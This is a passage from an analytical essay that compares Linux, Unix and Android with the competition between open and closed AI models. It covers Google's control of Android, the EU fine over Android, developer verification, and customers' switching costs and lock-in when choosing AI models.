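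The iPhone also complicates LeCun's statement that the older systems were "completely wiped out". Parts of iOS descend from Berkeley's Unix, whose licence allowed Apple to build a closed product on it.

### When can a closed system survive a free rival?

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, both then at Harvard Business School, built a mathematical model to explain how Windows could hold out against Linux. In every period a new group of users arrives. Each of them either buys Windows or takes Linux for nothing, and old users drop out at a constant rate, *d*. If a share *q* of the newcomers buys Windows, the number of people using each system (its installed base) changes as follows:

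- change in the Windows base = *q* − *d* × (Windows base)
- change in the Linux base = (1 − *q*) − *d* × (Linux base)

Windows and Linux both improve as more people use them, because users report faults and other companies write programs for a popular system. But Linux improves more per user, since its users can also repair the code. So the two economists measure Windows' lead as *y* = (Windows base) − *s* × (Linux base), where *s* is greater than 1. When *s* is 3, one new Linux user offsets three new Windows users. A higher *y* makes Windows more valuable and Linux less valuable.

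Windows starts out ahead, and Microsoft sets the price of Windows to earn the most over the long run. Linux has no owner and no strategy, and its price is always zero. If *b* is how much more the keenest buyer values Windows than Linux, and *q* is the share of buyers who choose Windows, Microsoft can charge *b* × (1 − *q*), so it has to charge less to sell to more people.

A high price therefore brings in money now but sends newcomers to Linux, which then improves and reduces what Microsoft can charge later. If Microsoft cared only about this year's profit, it would eventually lose the whole market. With more patience, it would keep its price low enough to hold Linux back. It could even give Windows away, and every newcomer would choose it as long as it was still the better system.

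Whether this works depends on *d*, the share of users who drop out in each period. If Microsoft gave Windows away forever, its base would level off at 1/*d* periods' worth of newcomers. Windows survives if that is more than the lead it needs to stay as good as Linux. If a tenth of users drop out in each period, for example, the base can reach ten, so Windows can survive if it needs a lead of six but not if it needs twelve. The condition doesn't depend on *s*, the speed at which Linux learns, because a patient Microsoft can stop Linux from getting enough users to learn from.

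Faster learning still costs Microsoft money. To keep a lead of six in this example, it has to sell to 90 per cent of newcomers when *s* is 3 and 96 per cent when *s* is 9, so its price falls from 10 per cent of *b* to 4 per cent. A free rival can therefore take most of a closed product's profit without driving it out of the market.

The result changes if some customers will use only Linux, because Microsoft cannot win them back with a lower price. If there are enough of these customers, or if *s* is high enough, Linux pushes Windows out. In data from 22 countries, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat found that Linux servers did better against Windows servers where government bodies promoted open source. The sample is small, and governments may have promoted Linux where it was already popular.

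Buyers' expectations can matter as well. Buyers will pay more for Windows today if they believe it will stay better than Linux, but Microsoft has to cut its price if they expect Linux to overtake it. Each side therefore gains by persuading people that it will win. Microsoft published reports on how costly Linux could be, and SCO, a company that claimed rights in Unix, threatened Linux users with lawsuits. LeCun's statement that open AI is "inevitable" favors the open side instead, and if enough developers believe him, they may help make it true.

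The model has only one closed seller, no hardware and no ongoing cost of developing software. According to the paper, a fixed development cost would make Microsoft more likely to leave the market eventually. The model doesn't cover Unix, but its conditions suggest why Unix vendors did worse than Microsoft. Unix users were split among several versions, so no vendor learned from all the users. No vendor could give its product away for long, because the price also had to cover a processor. Customers like the bank in Ohio had already decided to use Linux wherever they could.

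### Did Linux win in the way Zuckerberg describes?

Some evidence supports Zuckerberg's view that the freedom to modify Linux mattered early on. *Is Sun Missing The Point?* (Webster, 2000) recounts that Bob Young, who co-founded Red Hat, surveyed Linux users in 1996 and found that they chose it because they could "get under the hood". The same article claims that Sun lost several big contracts because its customers' engineers couldn't see or change the source code. People already using Linux in 1996 were hardly typical customers, and Young was building a business on it. But supercomputer centres also fit the pattern, since they have expert staff and need to adapt systems to unusual machines.

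O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* partly disagrees, arguing that Linux was never competing with Windows over "whose source was more available". That is probably right for most later buyers. A bank that moved its payroll from Solaris to Red Hat's Linux wanted cheaper machines and may never have read the kernel's source code.

Zuckerberg is also right about cost, but he leaves out hardware, which was the larger part of the saving. He has the order of events right when he says Linux later became better and more secure than any closed Unix, but better quality can't have caused most of the switch. Gartner, in a forecast that treats 2014 as still in the future, expected Linux to have passed Unix in scalability and reliability by 2017. Linux was good enough for most work years earlier. It had been shipping more copies than Unix since at least 2000 and earning more since 2012. Rasit told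 Sartain in 2013 that some customers still preferred Unix partly for its security and encryption features.

### Infrastructure that nobody wants to compete on

*How much will openness matter to AI?*, an essay from the technology magazine InfoWorld that the news digest Briefly summarises under the same title, offers the rival explanation that open source wins in technologies that have become "infrastructure that everyone needs but no one wants to compete on". On this view, Google, Facebook and Amazon had nothing to gain from a better private kernel, so they shared the cost of maintaining Linux and competed on search, social networks and cloud services instead.

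Unlike Zuckerberg's account, this explains why Google and Facebook contributed code to Linux. They mostly ran it on their own servers, so the GPL seldom obliged them to publish anything, but a private version would have cost more to maintain. It also explains why Microsoft supports Linux in its cloud, where it rents out computers, but has kept Windows closed on the desktop, where it earns money from the operating system itself.

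"No one wants to compete on it" was not true of operating systems in 2000, when Sun and Hewlett-Packard very much wanted to compete on them and made good money doing so. The server operating system became a commodity partly because Linux was free and IBM and Intel backed it. The claim therefore partly describes the market after Linux had won, and the same could be said of any winner in hindsight.

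The explanation is more useful when applied in advance, by asking whether the companies with enough money to build the technology earn their income from it or from related products. IBM and Intel earned theirs from products related to the operating system, while Microsoft and Apple earned theirs from the operating system itself. According to the essay, open models will serve as a foundation for AI, and the profits will come from safety controls, specialised agents and exclusive data. That may suit a company that sells chips or advertising, but one that depends on selling access to its best model has the same reason to keep it closed that Microsoft had with Windows.

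## How much of Android does Google control?

Google gives Android away for much the same reason that IBM supported Linux. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and cheap phones bring more people to its search engine. But IBM worked on Linux alongside Intel, Red Hat and many others, and none of them could decide alone what went into it. Google writes most of Android itself, decides when outsiders see the code, and owns the apps that most people expect on an Android phone.

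### The three layers of an Android phone

The software on a typical Android phone has three layers, each with its own terms.

| Layer | What it does | Terms | Who decides what goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Runs the processor, memory and other hardware | GPL: a company that ships a changed version must offer the source code | Torvalds and the other kernel maintainers, with Google deciding on its own version |
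| Android Open Source Project (AOSP) | Runs apps, draws the screen, manages permissions | Mostly the Apache License 2.0: anyone may change the code and keep the changes private | Google |
| Google's apps and services | App store, maps, search, notifications | Closed, and available to phone makers only by contract | Google |

In the Android Open Source Project's *AOSP frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, Google explains how it runs the middle layer. Outsiders can propose changes, but the people who approve them are typically Google employees. For example, Google would turn down a second programming interface for apps (the set of commands an app uses to make the system do things), so anyone who wants one has to maintain a fork.

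The top layer includes the Play Store and Google Play services, a background program that supplies other apps with notifications, maps and location. A taxi app that relies on this program may install on a phone without Google's software, but then show no map and never alert the passenger that the car has arrived. When LeCun counts Android phones as open systems, he is describing the two lower layers.

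### What a phone maker had to sign

Anyone can build a phone on the Android Open Source Project (AOSP) without Google's permission, but a maker that also wanted the Play Store had to sign contracts with Google. *The Court of Justice upholds Google's fine of around €4.1 billion* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes three kinds of these contracts.

- Under a distribution agreement, a maker could license the Play Store only if it also installed Google Search and the Chrome browser.
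- Under an anti-fragmentation agreement, a maker could install the Play Store and Google Search only if it promised not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved.
- Under a revenue-share agreement, Google gave makers and mobile networks part of its advertising income if they installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

The anti-fragmentation agreement did the most to discourage forks, because it covered every device a company sold. A maker that sold one phone with a fork risked losing the Play Store on all its others. In 2012 Acer canceled the launch of a phone that ran Aliyun, an operating system from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba said that Google had threatened to stop working with Acer on Android. Google replied that Aliyun was an incompatible version of Android, and that Google's partners had promised not to sell incompatible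 versions.

Amazon could ignore all this because it sold no devices with Google's apps. Since 2011 it has sold Fire tablets with its own fork of Android and its own app store. But Amazon would have had trouble getting other companies to adopt the fork. In 2018 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law, reported evidence that Google's conduct had kept several large manufacturers from making devices that used it.

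### Huawei with Google's apps and without them

Huawei, the Chinese phone maker, has sold Android phones both with and without Google's apps. Until 2019 it licensed the apps, as most of its competitors did, and its phones sold very well in Europe. In May 2019 the American government restricted what American companies could supply to Huawei, so Google could no longer license its apps for Huawei's new models.

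Huawei could still use AOSP, because AOSP is public. In September it launched a new flagship phone, the Mate 30, on Android but without the Play Store, YouTube or Google Maps. It offered developers a billion dollars in support to publish in its own app store. Developers also had to replace any parts of their apps that used Google Play services with ones that used Huawei's equivalent.

Customers outside China noticed the loss of Google's services on Huawei phones much more than customers in China, where Google's services are blocked and phones already came with other app stores. The market-research firm Canalys estimated that in the second quarter of 2020 Huawei's shipments rose 8 per cent in China and fell 27 per cent abroad. The loss of Google's services may not explain the whole difference, because the pandemic hit countries at different times and some Chinese customers bought Huawei out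 of patriotism. But the figures predate the full effect of American chip restrictions that September, after which Huawei struggled to make enough phones.

Huawei still benefited a lot from Android's openness. If it had licensed a closed system, it would have had no operating system for the Mate 30. AOSP kept it in business while it developed its own system, HarmonyOS, whose newer versions no longer run Android apps. Few companies could have afforded that, and Huawei also had an enormous home market where users didn't depend on the Play Store.

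### The European case

The European Commission opened its investigation of Android in April 2015, according to the trade publication PPC Land. In July 2018 it decided that Google had abused a dominant position and fined the company €4.34 billion. In the Commission's view, Google used all three kinds of contract to protect its lead in search and the resulting advertising income.

Google appealed. In September 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld most of the decision but threw out the part about certain revenue-share agreements, and set the fine at €4.125 billion. Google appealed again, and on 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal, so the fine stands.

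The Court of Justice accepted that people tend to stay with preinstalled apps, and that Google had not shown that quality or preference alone explained this. It also accepted that the anti-fragmentation agreements were liable to limit the market for incompatible versions of Android. But it held that the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without the contracts. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that an incompatible version would have succeeded if Google had left phone makers free to sell one.

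There is some evidence that Android forks might not have succeeded even without Google's contractual restrictions. After the European Commission's 2018 decision, Google let companies sell forks in Europe alongside their approved phones, but no fork has since taken a significant share of European sales. The change may have come too late, because the Play Store had already had a decade to attract developers. Another possibility, supported by Huawei's experience, is that phones without Google's services are hard to sell regardless of the contracts.

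### Google's defence

Google argues that compatibility rules keep Android from splitting into versions that can't run each other's apps. The argument is credible because Unix vendors split their system in this way, which hurt their customers. A developer who writes one banking app for phones from Samsung, Xiaomi and Motorola benefits from the rules.

Google also enforces compatibility in a milder way, by testing devices and making only those that pass eligible for the Play Store. This protects banking apps on every approved phone. It is harder to see why a Samsung phone that passes should lose the Play Store because Samsung also sells a tablet that fails. Google owns the Android trademark and can refuse to let a fork use it, which weakens any argument that a bad fork would damage Android's name. The European courts rejected Google's justifications for the anti-fragmentation agreements.

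The second part of the defence is that Google pays for Android's engineers and charges nothing for the code, so it has to earn the money back elsewhere. It did so by putting Search and Chrome on phones. When the Commission stopped it from tying them to the Play Store, Google began charging phone makers for its other apps on phones sold in Europe, and The Verge reported fees of up to $40 a phone. So the bundle did pay for something that makers valued. The Commission answered that Google also made billions of dollars a year from the Play Store, and would have earned plenty from search advertising without the restrictions. Neither argument shows how much Google would have spent on Android if it had expected to earn less from it.

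Google says Android has widened choice. After the July ruling, it told reporters that Android had enabled "thousands of device makers to build affordable smartphones" (Security Affairs, *Europe Confirms Record €4.1B Penalty Against Google for Android Practices*). That is true, and it matters to people who can't afford an iPhone. A person whose Samsung breaks can buy a Xiaomi and keep nearly all the same apps, though most customers still depend on Google. The Commission's complaint was about search engines, browsers and forks, where Google's contracts narrowed choice.

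### Private development and fewer releases

In March 2025 Google moved all remaining work on Android into its private copy of the code. According to Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private, and here's why* (2025), most of the core system was already developed in private, and only some components, such as the Bluetooth software, were still developed in public. Google's engineers had been wasting time reconciling the private and public copies, which kept diverging. Google promised to keep publishing the source code of each new version.

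Companies that license Google's apps can still see Google's private copy of the Android code before Google releases it. Everyone else works from the last public release, so an outside programmer may be fixing a fault in code that Google changed weeks earlier.

Three months later, Google published Android 16 without the device-specific code for its Pixel phones, which developers of forks had relied on to get their versions running. *Rumour* (Holwerda, 2025) discussed speculation that Google was about to end AOSP. Google has kept AOSP going but slowed its code releases. It used to publish the code for nearly every quarterly version, usually within days of the version reaching Pixel phones. The code for the September 2025 version took two months, as heise online's *Android* noted, and in January 2026 Google cut the schedule to two releases a year. Google told Android Authority that this would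 simplify development and give outside developers more stable code, and that monthly security patches would continue (*Google will now only release Android source code twice a year*, 2026).

In September 2026, Google released an update to Android 17 for Pixel phones without publishing its source code. GrapheneOS (2026), a project that makes a security-focused fork for Pixel phones, complained that this was the first update since Honeycomb, a tablet version from 2011, to give app developers new interfaces without a source release. Google's list of changes supports the complaint. Rudra (2026), in *GrapheneOS Isn't Happy With Google Over Pixel's Widening Head Start*, counts one new package of interfaces and changes to sixteen others.

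GrapheneOS also made a more serious accusation, that some of the security fixes in Google's September bulletin for Pixel phones were for standard Android code and that other manufacturers would not get them until December. If that is right, Google's promise about monthly patches has a gap. Rudra adds that GrapheneOS had already adapted its system to the September update but did not have permission to release the result.

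Google has to share the source code for Android's kernel because the kernel is licensed under the GPL. GrapheneOS asked Google for GPL-covered code on 1 September and received it a little over two weeks later, which was slow. Google had no such duty for the rest of Android, so GrapheneOS could only wait for Google to release that code.

Google waited until December to publish the code for its September Android update, and has now published the code for the December update too. Keverenge (2026), in *Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code*, expects the next full release with Android 18 in the second quarter of 2027. The delays make forks later and more laborious to maintain, but forks have coped so far. GrapheneOS had already moved to the December version by the time Keverenge's article appeared, though it had to work out some changes to the Pixel's drivers from the finished binaries.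 LineageOS, a volunteer-run fork for many makers' phones, moved to Android 17 in October, faster than usual.

### Who may write an Android app?

Android owners have always been able to sideload apps, which means installing them from outside the official store. In August 2025 Google announced that it would require the developers of such apps to register with it. Under the timetable in the Android Developers Blog (2025), any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand from September 2026 would have to come from a verified developer. Certified devices, which ship with Google's services, make up more than 95 per cent of Android devices outside China, according to figures from F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, reported in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

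Google later narrowed the first phase to apps from seven stores, including its own and those of Samsung and Xiaomi. The rule took effect in the four countries on 30 September 2026. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the rule will go worldwide from January 2027, again starting with the seven stores, and extend to every source of apps over the following months.

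Google's reason for checking developers' identities is fraud. Forsythe (2026), who manages the verification programme at Google, writes in *Android developer verification* that criminals hide behind anonymity to spread harmful apps. At present, a scammer who persuades someone to install a fake banking app can return the next day under a new name, and an identity check makes that harder. Google promises in *Understanding Android developer verification* that sideloading is "not going anywhere".

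The opponents include F-Droid, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Free Software Foundation. Their campaign, Keep Android Open, objects that a developer will have to pay Google a fee, accept its terms, show government identification and list every app. It argues that people bought their phones on the understanding that they could run whatever software they chose.

Google has made some concessions. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing an identity document. Experienced users can install unregistered apps from a computer or through what Google calls an advanced flow. Rudra describes this as changing the developer settings, waiting 24 hours and clicking past several warnings. Google says that registered apps already account for more than 99 per cent of installations. So most people will never notice the rule, but the rest may include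 the apps whose authors most need anonymity, for example because they have reason to fear a government.

Google can enforce the rule on most Android phones because they carry its software. In June it began automatically installing a new system service that checks whether a developer has registered, even on phones bought years before. Someone who replaces Google's software with a fork like LineageOS and leaves out Google's apps escapes the check, but their bank's app may not run.

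### Control from above an open model

At least one Google engineer saw early on that the same approach might work for AI. In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published his leaked memo, titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". The engineer argued that free models were catching up with Google's and OpenAI's, and that Google should publish more of its own. "The value of owning the ecosystem cannot be overstated", he wrote, and he cited Chrome and Android as examples of Google doing this successfully. He thought Meta was the clear winner so far, because outsiders were improving its model for free.

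The memo, which was one employee's opinion and not Google's policy, recommends open models for nearly the opposite reason to Zuckerberg's. Zuckerberg told developers that open models would free them from a powerful supplier, while the engineer told Google that open models would help it become one. Android suggests that both can be right, because developers can have freedom in one layer of a system while the supplier holds power in another.

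Suppose a company publishes the weights of a good model and also runs a personal agent based on it. The agent reads a customer's email, books her flights and pays her bills. It stores two years of her preferences and works with a few thousand add-ons from airlines, banks and shops, which the company has approved for its store. The customer can download the weights whenever she likes, and the model will write and reason as well as the agent does, but it won't come with the memory, the accounts or the add-ons. Her position is roughly that of someone in Munich who bought Huawei's Mate 30, which ran Android without Google's apps or app store.

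A company can also keep control by offering a new model on its own cloud service first and publishing the weights later, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This gives the company a head start like the Pixel's. It can control the name, as Meta did when the Llama 3.1 licence required products based on the model to display "Built with Llama". It also decides whether outsiders will get a next version.

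A company that publishes weights has less power than Google in some respects. It cannot change a model running on a hospital's own machines, whereas Google can add a service to a phone it didn't sell. A model also doesn't need drivers for each new handset, so a hospital that is happy with its current version can keep it for years. Google could dictate terms to phone makers because it could withhold the Play Store, and no publisher of open weights seems to have anything that valuable yet. The personal agent that Zuckerberg proposed in August 2026 could become similarly valuable if enough businesses build only for it.

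Companies can benefit from copying Android. Amazon built a business on its fork, and Huawei survived on AOSP when Google's licences stopped. But Android does not show that most users of an open system become independent. Hardly any Android owners have used their freedom to leave Google, because the apps and services they would miss were never open source. Similarly, how independent an open model makes its users depends on what would still work if the company behind it withdrew everything except the weights.

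## Would open models prevent lock-in?

A customer with a copy of a model's weights can keep using that model whatever its developer does next. This takes away much of a supplier's power, but switching models still costs money, and a business buys other things along with a model. In the July 2026 letter that NVIDIA published, the signatories say customers want to know they won't "lose the knowledge and capabilities they build over time", but having the weights only partly protects against that loss.

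### What can a closed supplier do to its customers?

Suppose an insurer sends every claim to a supplier's servers, where a closed model summarizes it. The supplier could do several things the insurer would dislike, and open weights would prevent some of them.

| What a closed supplier can do | If the insurer runs an open model itself | If the insurer rents an open model from a host |
|---|---|---|
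| Raise the price | Prevented, though machines and electricity cost money | The host can, but the insurer can try another host |
| Change the model | Prevented | The host can change how it runs the model |
| Withdraw the model | Prevented | The host can, but the insurer can find another or run the model itself |
| Alter the terms | Mostly prevented for the copy it has, depending on the licence | The host can alter its own terms |
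| See the data | Prevented | The host can see it |

Most businesses would be in the right-hand column because they reach models through an API, a connection that lets a firm's software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most common way for enterprises to adopt AI.

Renting an open model still gives a customer some choice of host. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted 16 hosts for the open model DeepSeek-V3, whereas only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price.

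Changing hosts takes some work too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts of the same open model differ in speed, reliability, the length of text they accept and how their connections behave. Some may also run the model with its weights rounded to fewer digits, which saves memory but can change the answers. The insurer would have to rerun its tests, though it could probably keep its prompts.

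### What customers still depend on

Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. An insurer that switches from a closed model to an open one on Amazon's cloud still pays Amazon, and Amazon still has to buy chips. Even Moonshot AI ran short of machines in July 2026, and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing its model Kimi K3.

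Fine-tuning also makes it harder to switch models. With open weights, the insurer owns the fine-tuned version and can take it to any host, but the changes work only on the model it started from. To move from a Llama model to a Qwen one, the insurer has to fine-tune again, which is fairly easy if it kept its training examples and the software that processed them.

The insurer's staff have also spent months adjusting their prompts to one model's quirks and writing tests around its typical mistakes. If they use an agent such as Claude Code or Codex, they have given it passwords and permissions and connected it to other programs. Taboga counts all of this, which exists outside the model's weights, as switching costs.

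Moving a stored conversation to another provider is fairly easy, because the customer pays extra only once per conversation. A provider keeps a processed copy of text it has recently read, called a cache, and charges much less to read that text again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compares a DeepSeek service that had a conversation's history in its cache with a Qwen service that did not. For a history of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the Qwen service charged about 25 times as much, though this was still 44 per cent less than DeepSeek charged to read the same text without a cache. After the first request, the new provider has the history in its cache too.

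That experiment covers only text the customer can copy. A consumer assistant may also have learned its user's habits and preferences, and Taboga notes that this knowledge is hard to transfer between providers.

Finally, the customer depends on the developer for new versions. Li and colleagues found that people went on using older models after newer ones came out, so a customer can choose not to upgrade. But newer models quickly replace the most popular ones. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. None of the ten most popular models there in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. In August 2026, Meta's most advanced model on the market, Muse Spark 1.2, was available to outsiders only through Meta. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), the company planned to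 release the model's weights. Customers waiting for the weights had no say in when Meta would release them.

### When is it worth switching?

A customer gains by moving to another model if:

yearly saving × years of use > switching cost + value of lost quality

A hypothetical insurer spends $1 million a year on a closed model. An open model would work just as well for half the price, but switching would cost $300,000 in engineers' time and testing. The insurer would save $500,000 a year, so it would recover the switching cost in about seven months and be $700,000 ahead after two years.

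If the open model gets two more claims wrong in every hundred, the insurer, which handles 500,000 claims a year, would have 10,000 extra mistakes to fix. At $40 of a clerk's time each, they would cost $400,000 a year. Over two years, the insurer would save $1 million on the model but spend $800,000 on mistakes and $300,000 on the move, leaving it $100,000 worse off. It would need three years to break even.

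Only the $300,000 is lock-in, because the $400,000 a year is what a better product is worth to this customer.

The rule also gives the most the closed supplier can charge before the insurer leaves. If the models are equally good, the limit is $650,000, which is the open model's $500,000 cost plus the switching cost of $150,000 a year over two years. The extra mistakes raise the limit to $1.05 million, so the supplier can keep charging $1 million.

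Customers have trouble estimating these figures. Kimi K3's price per token was roughly half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that running the same set of tests cost only 29 per cent less, by Taboga's figures. The number of years is also uncertain, because a better model may arrive in six months. Customers would bear some of the switching cost anyway, because they also have to retest their prompts when they upgrade to their current supplier's newest model.

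Most of these doubts become irrelevant if switching saves enough money. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### The savings that customers leave unused

Frank Nagle, who works at MIT and the Linux Foundation, and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech tried to measure how much money customers could save with open models. They collected daily usage and prices for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, and matched them with scores from public tests of science, programming and conversation. By their estimate, OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the market. Nagle and Yue found these averages:

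| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 79% | 21% |
| Share of revenue | 96% | 4% |
| Price per million tokens | $1.86 | $0.23 |
| Score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, relative to closed models | 100% | 90% |

Open models tended to match the scores of the best closed models within months. But they were used 63 to 88 per cent less than closed models with similar prices and scores, although this result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

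Nagle and Yue then simulated a switch to open models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less, and if they found one, they moved all the closed model's usage to it. For example, an open Qwen model scored 75 per cent on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67 per cent and cost $2.00. These switches would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57 to 80 per cent, depending on the test and on how they chose among the open models. They applied the median, about 71 per cent, to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion and calculated savings of $24.8 billion for 2025. Other estimates of the market's size put the figure as high as $48 billion.

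The simulation's switching rule assumes that moving costs nothing and that test scores capture all of a model's quality. Nagle and Yue acknowledge these limits, describing the unused savings as the value customers implicitly place on everything else. They say they can't separate the possible reasons customers forgo those savings.

Lock-in is probably not the main reason developers on OpenRouter don't use open models more, because they can try another model by changing a name in the request. Prompts written for one model can still cause some trouble with another. Lock-in may matter more elsewhere, as Nagle and Yue argue that customers who find it harder to switch probably use open models even less.

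The closed models may be better in ways the tests miss. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the best closed models' gains "feel totally unmeasured on public benchmarks". The insurer in the example cares about two mistakes in a hundred claims, which a science test won't reveal.

Buyers' response to prices fits this explanation. Across different models on OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026) finds that a 10 per cent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model and found that a 10 per cent lower price brought slightly more than 10 per cent more use. So buyers seem to care much more about price when the product is identical. But OpenRouter's software favours cheaper hosts by default, which may explain part of the second result.

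Habit explains some of the rest. Much of the usage that Nagle and Yue moved was on ageing closed models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and they note that some customers could also have saved by choosing a better and cheaper closed model. A customer that hasn't noticed its own supplier's newer product is more inattentive than locked in. Nagle and Yue also met people who thought running a foreign model on their own machines would still let foreign agents intercept their queries. The $24.8 billion is therefore a poor measure of the cost of lock-in.

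### How often do customers change supplier?

In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures asked 150 technical managers whether they had changed models or suppliers over the past year. Only 11 per cent had changed suppliers, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23 per cent had kept the model they had. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* calls switching "relatively easy, but increasingly rare". Menlo has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter.

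*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) argues that companies more often add a supplier than replace one, and other evidence from 2026 suggests the same. In a survey of about 500 respondents, the share of enterprises using Claude rose from 21 to 48 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now*. OpenAI's share fell only from a peak of 62 per cent to 56 per cent, so many of Claude's new customers must have kept OpenAI too. In another survey, of 100 large companies, more than 80 per cent spread their work over several models, according to *Andreessen Horowitz survey on enterprise AI*.

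Firms that have a second supplier may use it very little. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others relied on one model for over 90 per cent of their usage. They took this as a sign that firms were experimenting. Their data end in 2025, and agents that choose a model for each task may have changed the pattern since.

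Individuals seem to move between AI models more freely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of 170 active users had used at least two. But opening a second chatbot in a browser is much easier than rebuilding a claims system to work with a different model.

The largest shift was on OpenRouter, where closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 per cent of traffic in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July, according to Taboga. The volume of traffic to these closed models still nearly tripled over the same months, so existing customers may have stayed while most of the new work went elsewhere. One would expect this if switching is difficult but a new project can start with any model.

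### Is competition among closed models enough?

If a company can already move from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google, it may not need open weights to escape a bad supplier. Claude's rapid growth supports this objection, as does GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, which has a setting that picks a model for each task. Nagle and Yue calculated that total spending on OpenRouter would rise by only 1.0 to 3.5 per cent if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The increase would be small because companies such as Google also sell cheap closed models.

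That calculation assumes closed models' prices would stay the same, but without open competitors their suppliers might charge more. A few closed suppliers could raise prices at about the same time. An open model's developer has little control over the price of weights it has already released, since any company with enough chips can offer the model for little more than the cost of running it. In the insurer's case, this competition keeps the closed supplier from charging more than $650,000 a year.

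There is little direct evidence that open models hold down the prices of closed ones. Nagle and Yue think it likely but can't rule out other explanations. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models mostly kept their launch price while they were on sale, and that new versions often cost the same as the old ones. Customers got better models for the same money, but competition among closed suppliers could explain that as well as competition from open models could. Open models also put less pressure on prices if they fall behind, as the insurer's extra mistakes showed.

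Open weights have a clearer advantage when a supplier withdraws a model. Suppose a hospital has spent a year checking that a model summarises X-ray reports safely. If the supplier retires that model, a rival may have a good substitute, but the hospital has to repeat its checks on it. If the hospital has the weights, it can keep using the version it approved. A marketing agency that always wants the newest model would gain almost nothing from this.

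Satya Nadella goes further in Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, saying that a company that makes models may suffer a "winner's curse", because it does the hard work but a single copy could turn its model into a commodity. He expects the value to go to whoever has the data and the software around the model. Microsoft has plenty of both, so this forecast favors his company. But if he is right, customers will have more to fear from the company that stores their data than from the one that makes the model.

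### Open protocols as another remedy

Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, and two colleagues argue in *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) that companies are competing to hold "context", the conversations, files and project data that make an assistant useful. Each use adds context, which improves the results and encourages more use. A customer who leaves has to build up that context again. Google's hold over phone makers likewise came from its apps and contracts, even though Android's code was free.

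Their remedy is open protocols, shared rules that let one company's software work with another's. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, standardises how an AI application connects to outside tools and data. Without a standard, five assistants and forty tools could need 200 connections. With one, each assistant and each tool only has to support the protocol once, for a total of 45 implementations. An insurer that has connected its claims database through MCP can try another assistant without rebuilding the connection. Anthropic has since passed the protocol to a foundation within the Linux Foundation.

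In an essay for O'Reilly Media, O'Reilly recalls that Unix worked as a collaborative project even under AT&T's proprietary licence, because its small programs exchanged text in a standard way and anyone could add another. He contrasts this with OpenOffice, which had an open licence but was one large block of code and never attracted much of a community. His colleague Addy Osmani told him that almost nobody Osmani works with changes a model's weights, but they constantly rewrite the software around it. These are only a few examples that favour his argument, but they suggest that an open licence alone doesn't make a product easy to replace.

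Protocols have weaknesses of their own. OpenAI's toolkit for putting other companies' apps inside ChatGPT worked with MCP but added poorly documented features that OpenAI did not intend for other platforms. Asimov's Addendum's *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* also reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and an open-source project later proposed bringing such features into the standard. Use of the protocol may also be concentrated. *MCP in Practice*, by Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, examined 2,874 MCP servers, the programs that connect a tool to the protocol. Ten of them had 46 per cent of the stars that programmers award on GitHub, though stars measure popularity better than use.

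A good protocol would reduce the insurer's $300,000 switching cost, but staff would still have to retest their prompts, and the protocol would not help if the supplier withdrew the model. A standard connection also does not oblige anyone to hand over a customer's history. O'Reilly Media's version of the trio's policy brief draws on open banking, where regulations let customers pass their account data to other firms, and argues that AI would need similar standards for data and security. Without such a rule, a company that profits from holding its customers' history has little reason to make leaving easy, even if it publishes its weights.

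## Who pays to train an open model?

Having a model's weights is enough until the customer wants a better model, and a better open model will exist only if somebody pays to train it. Many companies shared the cost of Linux, whereas Meta paid for Llama alone. By published estimates, writing the Linux kernel cost more than the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's July 2024 release, so a higher cost for AI does not seem to explain the difference.

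### The price of one training run

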